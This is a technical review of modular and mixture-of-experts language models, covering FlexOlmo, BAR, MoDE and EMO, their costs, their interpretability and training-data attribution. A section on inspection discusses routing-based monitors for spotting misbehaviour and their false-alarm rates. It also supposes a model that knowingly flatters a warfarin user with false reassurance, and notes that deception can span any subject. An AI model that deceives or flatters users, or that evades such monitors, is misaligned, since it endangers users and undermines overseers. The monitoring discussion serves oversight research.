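A hospital may be willing to contribute to a model but unable to share its records. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets such data owners train their own modules and share only the trained modules.

1. A central developer trains a dense model on public text. Theirs had 7 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens.
2. Each owner turns a copy of this model into an MoE with two experts per layer. Both experts start as copies of the public feedforward layer.
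3. The owner freezes one expert and the attention layers, then trains the other expert on private data, for 50 billion tokens in the experiments. The owner also trains a row of the router.
4. The developer collects the experts and router rows from all the owners and places them side by side around the public model.

Each expert's score comes from its own row of the router's matrix. To build the starting row for owner i, FlexOlmo averages the vectors of sample documents:

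rᵢ = (1/|Sᵢ|) Σ E(d)

The sum runs over the documents d in the sample Sᵢ, and E is a ready-made model that turns a document into a vector. Training then adjusts the row. To merge the modules, a developer only has to stack the rows, and can later remove an owner's module by deleting its row and its expert in each layer.

During training, an owner's row competes only with the public row. Nothing teaches the row for mathematics to give way to the row for code. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative bias bᵢ to each private expert, so that it beats the public expert only if

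rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_pub · x

Suppose the public expert scores 2.0 on a token of code, the mathematics expert 2.1 and the code expert 3.0. A bias of −0.5 on the mathematics and code experts lowers their scores to 1.6 and 2.5, so the mathematics expert falls below the public expert while the code expert stays above it. The full model uses the four highest-scoring of its eight experts on each token. FlexOlmo divides its parameters by data source in training but selects experts separately for each token at run time.

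#### Why the experts need a common anchor

Training beside the frozen public expert is the most important part of the recipe. Shi and colleagues tested it on a smaller model with four experts (public text, mathematics, educational text and code) and averaged the scores on 24 tasks:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Mathematics specialist alone | 42.5 |
| FlexOlmo without coordinated training | 38.8 |
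| FlexOlmo without the bias or document-based starting rows | 44.4 |
| FlexOlmo without the bias | 45.8 |
| FlexOlmo | 46.7 |

Without coordination, the merged model did worse than one of its own specialists. It scored 19.3 in mathematics, compared with 51.5 for the coordinated version. Experts trained in isolation diverge from each other and from the original model, and their outputs no longer combine well. With coordination, each expert learns to work with the same public model, and so indirectly with the other experts.

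Singha, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *DistMoE*, give a useful way to see this. If h_pub is the output of the public expert, hₘ is the output of private expert m and the routing weights α sum to one, the layer's output is equal to

y = h_pub + Σ αₘ(hₘ − h_pub)

Each private expert contributes a correction to the public expert. A private expert's influence depends on both the weight the router gives it and the size of its correction. If two experts each have a weight of 0.25 but one makes corrections four times as large, it moves the result four times as far.

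Singha and colleagues found this kind of mismatch when they applied FlexOlmo's recipe to models that answer questions about images. In one model, the largest corrections were 1.58 times the smallest. They added a stage in which each owner adjusts the scale of its expert's outputs and retrains its part of the router, using its own data and a small public sample. The ratio fell to 1.02, but answers usually improved only modestly. On one visual question benchmark, for example, a 1.8-billion-parameter model went from 54.3 to 55.4. A larger model improved from 75.0 to 80.5 on a test of whether it describes objects that aren't there.

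The router also has to be trained. *KALAVAI* (2026) reports that giving separately trained specialists equal weight was 1.19% worse than using the best single specialist, while a trained router was 7.70% better. A more elaborate router gained almost nothing further, and the simple one matched the loss from sending each domain's text to its own specialist. Most of the benefit came from learning which specialist to use for each domain.

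#### How much does separate training give up?

Shi and colleagues compared FlexOlmo with an unrestricted MoE trained on all the data together. With the same compute as FlexOlmo, the unrestricted model could train on only half the data, and it scored 46.3, just below FlexOlmo's 46.7. With twice the compute, it could train on all the data, and it scored 51.5.

An optional step narrows the gap. Owners choose public documents that resemble their private ones, and the developer uses them to train the merged router a little further. This raised FlexOlmo's score to 47.8. The remaining shortfall is 3.7 points, about a third of what FlexOlmo had gained over the public model, though Shi and colleagues call it slight. An owner who can't legally pool data may accept this shortfall. A company that already holds all the data and has the extra compute would be giving up performance for the ability to remove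 modules.

### Modules that include attention

FlexOlmo's modules contain only feedforward layers, so an owner can't change how the model draws information from earlier tokens. Schafhalter, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Multi-Domain Adaptation of Language Models Using Modular Experts*, had tried larger modules. In their design, called MoDE, each expert consists of complete transformer layers, including attention, which run beside a frozen general model. A small gate sets the weights for adding their outputs together:

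y = α₀ f₀(x) + Σ αⱼ fⱼ(x)

where f₀ is a group of layers from the general model and fⱼ is the matching group from expert j. The general model had 18 layers and 1.58 billion parameters. Each expert added six layers and about 0.4 billion parameters.

MoDE's two experts were first trained separately, one on mathematics and one on code, and then trained together with the gate on a mixture of both. MoDE predicted the next token correctly 64.9% of the time across mathematics, code and English literature, compared with 64.3% for a general model retrained in full. Most of the advantage came from English, where MoDE scored 49.5% and the retrained model 48.0%, because MoDE left the general model's own layers unchanged.

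The joint training weakens that result as evidence for domain modules, because in the last step the mathematics expert also learned from code and the code expert from mathematics. When Schafhalter and colleagues froze the experts during that step, so that each had learned from a single domain, the average fell to 64.3%, level with ordinary retraining. Separate training therefore kept the domains apart without improving prediction, and two blank experts trained only on the mixture did slightly better, at 64.6%.

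*Train Separately, Merge Together* reports that freezing shared parts caused outright failure in BAR, a successor to FlexOlmo for post-training. BAR's tool-use expert had to learn special tokens for calling outside programs. It scored 46.4 on tool use with the embeddings and output layer unfrozen, but only 20.3 with them frozen, barely above the 19.6 of a model with no such training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also made no progress until the developers unfroze attention.

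BAR therefore unfreezes the shared parts in stages. They stay frozen while an expert trains on a large body of domain text. The embeddings and output layer become trainable when the expert learns to follow instructions, and all the shared parts become trainable during reinforcement learning. BAR then averages the different versions of the shared parts and trains a new router on 5% of the instruction data. The merged model scored 49.1 overall, compared with 50.5 for a dense model that repeated the later stages of training on every domain.

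However, BAR separates domains less cleanly than FlexOlmo. In FlexOlmo, private data changes only the owner's experts and router row. In BAR, some of what the model learns from a domain ends up in the averaged shared parts and stays there even if the domain's expert is deleted. The experts also aren't purely specialist, because training on mathematics instructions alone damaged general ability so much that the developers mixed general instructions into every expert's training.

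### EMO: document boundaries instead of labels

EMO relies on the fact that a document usually stays on one subject. Wang and colleagues let the router choose experts for each token, as in a standard MoE, but restrict it to the same pool of experts for all the tokens in a document. If documents on similar subjects keep using similar pools, groups of experts can specialise without anyone labelling the subjects.

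In each layer, the router first computes its usual weights pₜ for every token t. It then averages them over the document's T tokens and keeps the d experts with the highest averages:

D = Top-d of (1/T) Σₜ pₜ

Experts outside the pool D get a weight of zero. The weights of those inside are rescaled to add up to one:

p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σⱼ pₜ(j), with the sum over the experts j in D

Each token then uses its k highest-weighted experts from the pool. Take a three-token document, "warfarin thins blood", and a layer with six experts, a pool of three and two experts per token. The weights here are invented:

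| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Expert 6 | Standard MoE uses | EMO uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| warfarin | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| thins | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 4 and 2 | 2 and 5 |
| blood | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.05 | | |

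The pool contains experts 1, 2 and 5. Expert 4 has the highest weight for "thins", perhaps because it handles verbs, but it is left out because its weights for the other two tokens are low. Dividing the pool's weights for "thins" by their sum, 0.50, changes them from 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, so the token goes to experts 2 and 5. Expert 4 learns nothing from this document. Over many documents, this favours experts that are useful throughout a medical text over experts for verbs, and the trained model's routing did group tokens by topics such as health or US politics.

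The average covers the whole document, including text that comes after a given token. A model writing an answer has no later text to average, so an operator either chooses a subset of experts in advance or leaves them all available.

#### Pool size and load balancing

A model trained with the pool size fixed at 32 worked well with 32 experts but badly with other numbers. In a short training run, it scored 36.6 on the MMLU exams with 32 experts and 33.6 with all 128. Wang and colleagues therefore choose the pool size at random for each document, from the number of experts a token uses to the total number of routed experts. With this change, the scores on the same test were 37.0 with 32 experts and 38.1 with all 128.

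The other difficulty is the load-balancing penalty. Developers often compute it separately on each processor, so it covers only a few documents at a time and scatters related text across experts. In EMO, this worked against the pool rule and made training unstable. Wang and colleagues kept the penalty but counted expert use across all processors, so a medical document can use a small group of experts as long as other documents use the rest.

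#### What the trained model can do with fewer experts

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion of them for each token. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, with eight active at a time. Wang and colleagues trained the model on 1 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final stage. They also trained a standard MoE with the same architecture on the same data.

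To choose experts for a domain, an operator runs a few example questions through the model and keeps the experts with the highest average weights in each layer. Five examples were generally enough. Someone still has to specify the domain at this stage.

EMO lost about 1 percentage point on subject exams when 25% of its experts were kept, and about 3 when 12.5% were kept. The standard MoE lost roughly 10 and 15 points. Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, so the larger loss leaves the standard model scoring little better than chance there.

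The table shows EMO's scores without further training. The last column is for a standard MoE that followed the pool rule only in the final 50 billion tokens.

| Experts kept per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro, a harder version | GSM8K, school mathematics | MMLU, pool rule added late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 42.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
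| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 32.1 |

The late version was weaker at every size but still held up far better than the standard MoE. Developers may therefore be able to make an existing MoE partly modular with about 5% more training.

These averages leave out the exams' "other" category, a collection of miscellaneous subjects. In that category, EMO's subsets, tested in models from a shorter training run, did worse than models of the same size that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch. They take this as a sign that the experts specialise, which is plausible because no small group of experts should suffice for a category with no common subject. It also means that a subset's performance is limited by how well its task is described.

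With every expert available, EMO scored slightly below the standard MoE on four of five tests: 63.1 against 63.9 on a set of multiple-choice benchmarks, 57.9 against 59.7 on tasks with written answers, 18.5 against 19.3 on MMLU-Pro, and 12.0 against 13.9 on GSM8K. It scored slightly higher on MMLU, with 42.8 against 42.4. Wang and colleagues call this matching performance, though most of the differences favour the standard MoE. Results from a model with 1 billion active parameters and such low mathematics scores are weak evidence of whether the losses would shrink or grow in a frontier model.

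*CORTEX* (2026) assigns the existing parameters of a dense model to shared and domain-specific modules during training, instead of using separate experts. Some earlier methods penalised modules for resembling one another. *CORTEX* criticises this penalty because it can discourage useful sharing between domains.

### What the recipes cost

Most of these designs store many more parameters than they use on a token, and some also use more than the model they started from:

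| Model | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEMix | 7.0 billion | 1.3 billion | Dense model, 1.3 billion |
| FlexOlmo | 37 billion | 20 billion | Public dense model, 7 billion |
| MoDE with two experts | 2.4 billion | 2.4 billion | General dense model, 1.6 billion |
| EMO | 14 billion | 1 billion | Standard MoE of the same size |

Each extra owner adds about 4.3 billion parameters to FlexOlmo, which uses nearly three times as many active parameters as the public model because it runs four experts at once. EMO needs no more storage or compute than the standard MoE. An operator who keeps only 25% of EMO's experts needs memory for roughly 4 billion parameters instead of 14 billion.

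Running fewer modules can greatly reduce performance. With one expert active per token, BAR scored 31.1 overall, no better than the 31.3 of the model it started from, and its mathematics score fell from 56.2 to 12.2. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to run only the relevant module, although a better router might recover some of the loss.

Separate modules save the most compute when developers keep adding domains. If developers add four domains one at a time and retrain on every domain so far at each step, they process 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 domains' worth of data. If they train a separate expert for each domain, they process four domains' worth and do a little router training. Replacing BAR's code expert with a newer one raised its code score by 16.5 points and changed its other scores by less than 2. In MoDE, the general model and the experts could be placed on different chips,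 which made training up to 38% faster.

Merging specialists seems to weaken general conversation. BAR's chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7 after merging, compared with 43.2 after full retraining. In Singha and colleagues' larger image model, the score on open-ended questions dropped from 73.3 to 55.9 after merging, while a model trained on all the data together scored 76.2. Their smaller model's score fell under both approaches, so the specialised data may be part of the cause.

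BAR trains all its experts to work with one particular base model, so developers who upgrade that model must currently retrain every expert.

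## Does knowing which component ran make a model easier to inspect?

A modular model could be easier to inspect in two ways. First, an inspector could learn something about what the model was doing from knowing which modules ran, such as the medical module. Second, a module could be easier to understand internally than a slice of a dense model. Either could be true without the other, since a module can be accurately labeled even if nobody understands how it works internally.

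The information in a list of active modules depends first on what selected them. In GRAM, the operator turns modules on or off, so a record that the medical module was active just repeats the operator's decision. The same is true of DEMix when it picks an expert by a known label. The record is evidence of how the model processed a text only when a learned router chose the modules, as in EMO.

### What EMO's routing follows

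To find out which kinds of tokens EMO sends to similar experts, Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 training documents and recorded the probability that the router gave each expert for each token. They compressed these records and grouped tokens with similar ones into 32 clusters. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then gave each cluster a short name.

EMO's clusters had names such as "health, medical & wellness" and "US politics & elections". The same procedure on a standard MoE gave "prepositions", "proper names" and "definite articles". Most tokens from a document fell into one cluster in EMO but were spread across many in the standard model.

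EMO's training partly guarantees that last result, because it makes all the tokens in a document share a pool of experts. But the training rule doesn't force two medical documents to share a pool, so the recognisable topics are better evidence that the experts specialise by subject. The cluster names deserve some caution, since a language model asked to name a cluster will usually name even a loose one.

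A second analysis didn't rely on those names. Wang and colleagues took 20 million web pages already sorted into 24 domains under the scheme of Wettig and colleagues. They averaged the router's weights over each page and then over all the pages in a domain, which gave one vector per domain. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity:

similarity(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Two domains score 1 if they use the same experts in the same proportions and 0 if they share no experts. Most pairs of domains scored above 0.6 in the standard MoE and below 0.4 in EMO. If every domain spread its weight evenly over 32 experts, a score of 0.6 would mean that two domains shared about 19 experts, and 0.4 would mean about 13. The experts used by different domains overlap much less in EMO than in the standard model, though the overlap is still substantial.

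The separation was clearest in the later layers. Early layers showed little domain structure in either model, so an inspector would learn little from that part of the log. Each domain's vector is also an average over about 800,000 pages. Domains can differ clearly on average even when many individual pages look like they belong to another domain, and an inspector usually has to explain a single request.

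### Turning a mismatch into an alarm

Wang and colleagues propose using the routing record to flag mismatches, as in their example of a mathematics answer that strongly activates creative-writing experts.

The EMO paper suggests this monitor as future work but reports no test of it, and nobody else appears to have tested it on EMO. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, propose a similar monitor for modules trained on labelled dangerous capabilities. They hope a model's use of these modules will be harder to disguise than its written reasoning, but they call the approach underdeveloped and have only proposed experiments to test it.

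An alarm would need an estimate of the request's domain, a record of the usual routing for that domain, and a threshold for how far a request's routing may depart from it. Many departures would be harmless because a request can mix domains. School mathematics problems are often short stories about shopping or trains, and a user might ask for a proof in verse.

Nobody has measured the error rates, so this example uses invented numbers. A service receives 1,000,000 requests, and the model does something bad on 0.1% of them. The alarm catches 80% of the bad cases and goes off on 2% of the harmless ones.

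| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Alarm | 800 | 19,980 | 20,780 |
| No alarm | 200 | 979,020 | 979,220 |

About 4% of the alarms are real (800 of 20,780). At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend over 1,700 hours finding those 800 bad cases and would still miss 200 others.

Catching every bad case would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 4.8%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 44%.

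An alarm this poor could still be a useful first filter, because bad cases are 38 times as common among the flagged requests as among all requests. Suppose a slower second check confirms 90% of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. About 720 real alarms and 200 false ones would remain, so 78% would be real. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a strange, harmless request that triggers the first check may well trigger the second.

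A fair test would also compare the routing alarm with a classifier that reads only the prompt and the answer. If the classifier catches the same cases, the only benefit the company might get from the routing log is lower costs.

### Are experts easier to read inside?

The evidence for the second claim comes mostly from standard MoEs, whose experts have no assigned domains. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compares neurons inside MoE experts with neurons in dense feedforward layers to find out whether a concept has its own neuron or is spread over dozens.

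Their test covered 12 models and 58 concepts, drawn from parts of speech, LaTeX (a typesetting language), computer code and ordinary text. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the concept from k neurons, with k from 1 to 64. They chose the neurons whose average activity differed most between examples and non-examples. If the classifier does well with k = 1, that neuron is devoted to the concept.

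MoE experts often reached nearly the best possible score with a single neuron (k = 1), while dense models scored poorly at k = 1 and caught up as k grew. Size alone doesn't explain the gap. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, beat a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many. Models that ran a smaller share of their experts also had cleaner neurons. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, did worse than a Qwen model that runs about 6%, although the two also differ in many other ways.

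The comparison favours the MoEs in two ways. Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer of each dense model but the best expert in the best layer of each MoE, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from. They also tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent it. An expert that runs on one token in eight would keep about 625 of the 5,000 samples, and the highest of many scores from small samples tends to be too high.

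Filtering the tokens can also make a neuron look more selective than it is. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about both rivers and loans will look like a river neuron if it is tested only on texts about rivers. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examined this effect in a study of 23 open models. Expert neurons seemed unusually selective, with their strongest responses falling on few distinct tokens, but only when tested on the tokens that the router sent them. In two MoEs, the neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering algorithm sorted the same tokens instead of the router.

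Much of the clarity therefore seems to come from sorting the text. The sorting is still useful to an inspector, because the router limits which text each expert processes. But someone studying a dense model might get a similar benefit by sorting the text first.

#### Describing whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then moved from neurons to whole experts. For each one, they found the passages where it made the largest change to the model's internal vector, measured as

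gᵢ(x) · ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

where gᵢ is the weight from the router and Eᵢ(x) is the expert's output. A large weight isn't enough by this measure, since the router may select an expert that then contributes almost nothing. A language model read the top 20 passages and wrote a one-sentence description of the expert. Another used the description to pick out 10 passages where the expert was active from 10 where it was not.

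Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8. This isn't directly comparable with RouterInterp's 0.60 on OLMoE because the tests differ in difficulty. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.67 on this test, which had equal numbers of positive and negative passages, but 0.26 on RouterInterp's.

Herbst and colleagues tested whether the descriptions predict an expert's effect on the output by writing new sentences, each with a trigger word and a target word. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". An expert whose description concerns such idioms should run on the trigger and raise the target's score. They tested 30 OLMoE experts with 20 sentences each, and estimated how much each expert in the layer directly contributed to the target word. In most cases, the expected expert was among the top eight contributors. On sentences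 written for other experts, it ran 20% of the time.

OLMoE runs eight of its 64 experts on each token and the other 56 contribute nothing, so any expert that runs and helps the target word at all will be in the top eight. This makes the top-eight result weaker than it sounds. The 80% isn't impressive by itself either, since an expert would be inactive on 87.5% of tokens if the router spread them evenly. The useful evidence is the contrast between the two sets of sentences and the cases where the expected expert came first. The test didn't include ablation, so it estimates an expert's direct contribution to the output but doesn't show what the model would do without that expert.

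The descriptions suggest that a standard MoE is unlikely to contain a medical expert. Herbst and colleagues conclude that most experts perform narrow tasks. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another completes chemical names after fragments such as "amine". A Qwen expert handles the administrative geography of Iran. A few do resemble domain experts, such as one that works mostly on patents and legal documents.

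As a numerical check, they grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. They take this as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. Some of this increase is automatic, because merging fine categories into coarse ones can hide a difference but cannot create one.

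Herbst and colleagues warn against relying too much on short labels and recommend checking them with ablation and unusual inputs. Their work also doesn't establish whether the inside of a module trained on medicine would be easy to interpret. GRAM's medical module, for instance, runs on every token of a medical request, so it lacks the token-by-token sorting that seems to make ordinary experts look easy to interpret.

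### A small model designed for readability

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, built a model whose experts are simple enough to inspect directly. Each expert has one input direction and one output direction. It measures how strongly a token's vector points along the input direction, then adds a multiple of the output direction. The router places tokens and experts in the same 64-dimensional space and selects the experts closest in angle to the token.

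An inspector can compare an expert's output direction with the model's vocabulary and list the ten words it promotes most. One expert promotes "before", "after" and "prior", and another promotes European capitals. A third promotes "trouble", "pain", "disease" and "surgery", so it relates to misfortune as much as to medicine.

Ternovtsii and Bilak classed about 15% of their 8,192 experts as clear specialists and 65% as moderately mixed. These results don't support their description of such experts as having a single meaning "by construction". An expert with a single output direction can still promote a mix of unrelated words.

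Their interventions go further than those of Herbst and colleagues, because they changed the experts and watched the output:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Push the routing towards a time expert | Probability of time words up 321% (median of 44 prompts) |
| Block one time expert | Probability of time words down 34% |
| Block one geography expert | Probability of place names down 23% |
| Replace the geography expert's output direction | Probability of place names down 46%, no change on unrelated prompts |
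| Block one number expert | No measurable change |

Blocking a random expert had no effect either, but that is a weak control. At most 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer run on a token, so a randomly chosen expert would almost never have been running. Blocking a different expert that was running would have been a fairer comparison. Ternovtsii and Bilak similarly attribute the number expert's result to the router rarely selecting it for the test prompts. The list of promoted words shows what an expert would do if it ran, so an inspector also needs the routing record to see whether it ran.

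The researchers could also steer a version of the model that used an ordinary router, so control doesn't require geometric routing. Geometric routing does, however, let an inspector find the relevant expert from its position, without running test prompts.

These results come from models of 76 to 84 million parameters trained on Wikipedia articles, and Ternovtsii and Bilak make no claim about large models. Steering towards military or legal words raised the probability of those words by only about 20%. The researchers suspect that content relevant to safety is spread over more experts.

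### Dense networks may be more readable than assumed

Several researchers now dispute that dense networks are hard to read, an assumption behind the argument for readable modules. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the dense model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

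The new figures come from preliminary audits and depend on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether that is one job or several is partly subjective. The remark most relevant to the comparison with modules is that dense and MoE models "seem roughly similar".

Cammarata's estimate and the result from Herbst and colleagues can both be true, despite appearing to conflict, because Herbst and colleagues chose a concept and looked for a neuron devoted to it, while Cammarata chose a neuron and looked for its function. A dense model could have neurons with one clear function each but none that specifically recognises prepositions. For the same reason, Cammarata's estimate is consistent with the failure of Armstrong and colleagues to find medical neurons in dense models.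 A neuron that responds only to words for blood has one function, but it will activate on history questions about battles as well as on biomedical questions.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it respond. In the dense model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact. Knowledge about warfarin could therefore be scattered across a dense model and still be readable piece by piece. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely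 as the features of a sparse autoencoder, which must be trained separately.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, provides less evidence about dense models because it studies an MoE, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the model's experts raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages the neuron responds to from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is an easy comparison.

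Even if every neuron were readable, an inspector would have a great many to read. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family of dense models, the number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Domain modules could help because an inspector who knew that only the core and the medical module had run could ignore the neurons in every other module, though much of the computation would still happen in the core.

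It is also unclear how far the descriptions generalise. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability research set out to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including behaviour in domains outside the training data. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail in those situations.

### A location is not an explanation

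Suppose the person on warfarin adds that they have taken ibuprofen for years and feel fine. The model could correctly warn them about bleeding. It could get the interaction wrong, or it could represent the risk correctly and still reassure them because that is what they seem to want to hear. All three answers would probably use the medical module, and their lists of active modules could be identical. The name "medicine" shows where some of the computation happened and which training data shaped that part of the model, but not what the module computed or how the rest of the model used the result.

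Neuroscientists call this problem reverse inference. A brain region that is active during fear may also be active during surprise or effort, so its activity doesn't establish that a person is afraid. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability research has similar weaknesses. Their title comes from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. They note that several common interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. A team that labels modules by what they respond to could also run its procedure on an untrained network and discard any kind of label that appears there.

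The problem remains even for single neurons. Shone and Dunlap describe one that adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its effect on the output is the same in both cases, but an inspector who saw only that it was active could not tell whether the model was discussing hacking or scripture.

Deception and flattery are harder still, because they can occur in any subject. A model needs to know about a drug to lie about it, and some law to lie about a contract. Developers could try to train a deception module from labelled examples, but the model would use it for honest work too. Watts and Sokol point out that experts tied to deception might run when a model is only judging whether something it has read is true.

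A little direct evidence suggests that routing doesn't clearly separate harmful from harmless intent. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compared the experts that Mixtral used on 10 harmless and 10 harmful prompts. Most experts ran on both groups, and only a few ran clearly more often on one. Twenty prompts are very few, and Mixtral's experts are unusually unspecialised, so EMO's routing might separate the two better. But EMO's training encourages experts to specialise by document subject, and harmful and harmless requests often share a subject.

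Neuron-level monitoring, which doesn't require a model to have domain modules, has at least been tested on this kind of problem. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what made them respond and what they added to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing a finetuned model's neurons with those of the original also helped an auditor find behaviours that the researchers had hidden in the finetuned model.

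## Can an output be traced to the data behind it?

A medical module can run on the warfarin question even if nothing in its training data affected the answer. To find out whether a source of data was responsible for an output, researchers compare the real model with one trained without that source. The source's influence is the difference between the two models' outputs. In symbols, for a source A and an answer y:

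influence(A) = L(y, trained without A) − L(y, trained on everything)

Here L is the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the answer. Suppose the real model assigns a probability of 60% to a correct warning about ibuprofen, and a model trained without a certain medical journal would assign it 20%. The losses are 0.51 and 1.61, so the journal's influence is the difference, 1.10. If the second model would also assign the warning 60%, the journal's influence is zero, even if the warning matches a sentence in the journal word for word.

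This definition leaves some choices open. Removing a large source would normally shorten training as well, so *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) compares two models trained for the same number of steps. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in experiments on a small image classifier, removing an example and changing its weight in training gave different rankings of the most influential examples, even when both effects were computed exactly.

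Influences also don't simply add up. If the journal and a hospital leaflet both contain the warning, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both lowers the probability to 20%. Each source then has an influence of zero, but the pair has an influence of 1.10. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) point out in *STRIDE* that the main methods for estimating influence assume that influences do add up.

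### What tracing costs in a dense model

Shi and colleagues trained FlexOlmo's 7-billion-parameter public model on 512 processors for three days, which is about 37,000 processor-hours. Testing one source's effect by retraining such a model without it would take another run of similar size. One run may not be enough, because training is partly random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) explains that removing a single example changes the result so little that researchers need many runs to tell the effect from noise. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, checking attributions by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

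Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. The influence of a training document z on an answer q is approximately

I(z, q) = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

where g_z is the gradient of the loss on the document, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each parameter would change that loss. The gradient g_q is the same for the answer, and the matrix H describes how the training loss curves around the model's final parameters. A document scores highly if the parameter changes that would improve the model's prediction of the document would also improve its prediction of the answer.

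The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models. H is also far too large to compute, so every practical method approximates it. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compressed the stored gradients enough to search 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a 70-billion-parameter model. The model's pretraining data would be much larger.

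The estimates are still unreliable for facts. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models with and without the sentences that support particular facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They then used three influence methods to look for those sentences. With the best method, only 35% of the sentences ranked in the top ten mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Warsaw and Poland. For a model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top sentences from one method mentioned only one.

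Some of these apparent misses may be real influences. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the supporting sentences, the Wikipedia model's accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model lost 261 facts but gained others, partly because removing sentences about Warsaw made it less likely to answer "Warsaw" instead of "Prague" to questions about the Czech Republic. A model can therefore learn a fact without the documents that state it, and documents about something else can affect whether it learns that fact.

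A fact is harder to trace to its sources when it appears in many training documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents the model had learned each one from. As they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share recovered by the influence method TRAK fell from about 90% to below 10%, and the share recovered by another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Part of this decline may come from the definition of influence, since removing one of 50 documents about a fact should change very little. Yu and colleagues raised the share of correct documents recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points by changing the loss used for the gradients and counting only each document's most relevant tokens.

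### Testing a source with a switch

Isonuma and Titov tried a substitute for retraining that takes less compute. They trained a finished model to get worse at predicting one dataset, then measured how its predictions on other text changed. On a model with 125 million parameters and eight pretraining datasets, the method matched the results of retraining better than influence functions did. It still requires a separate training run for each dataset.

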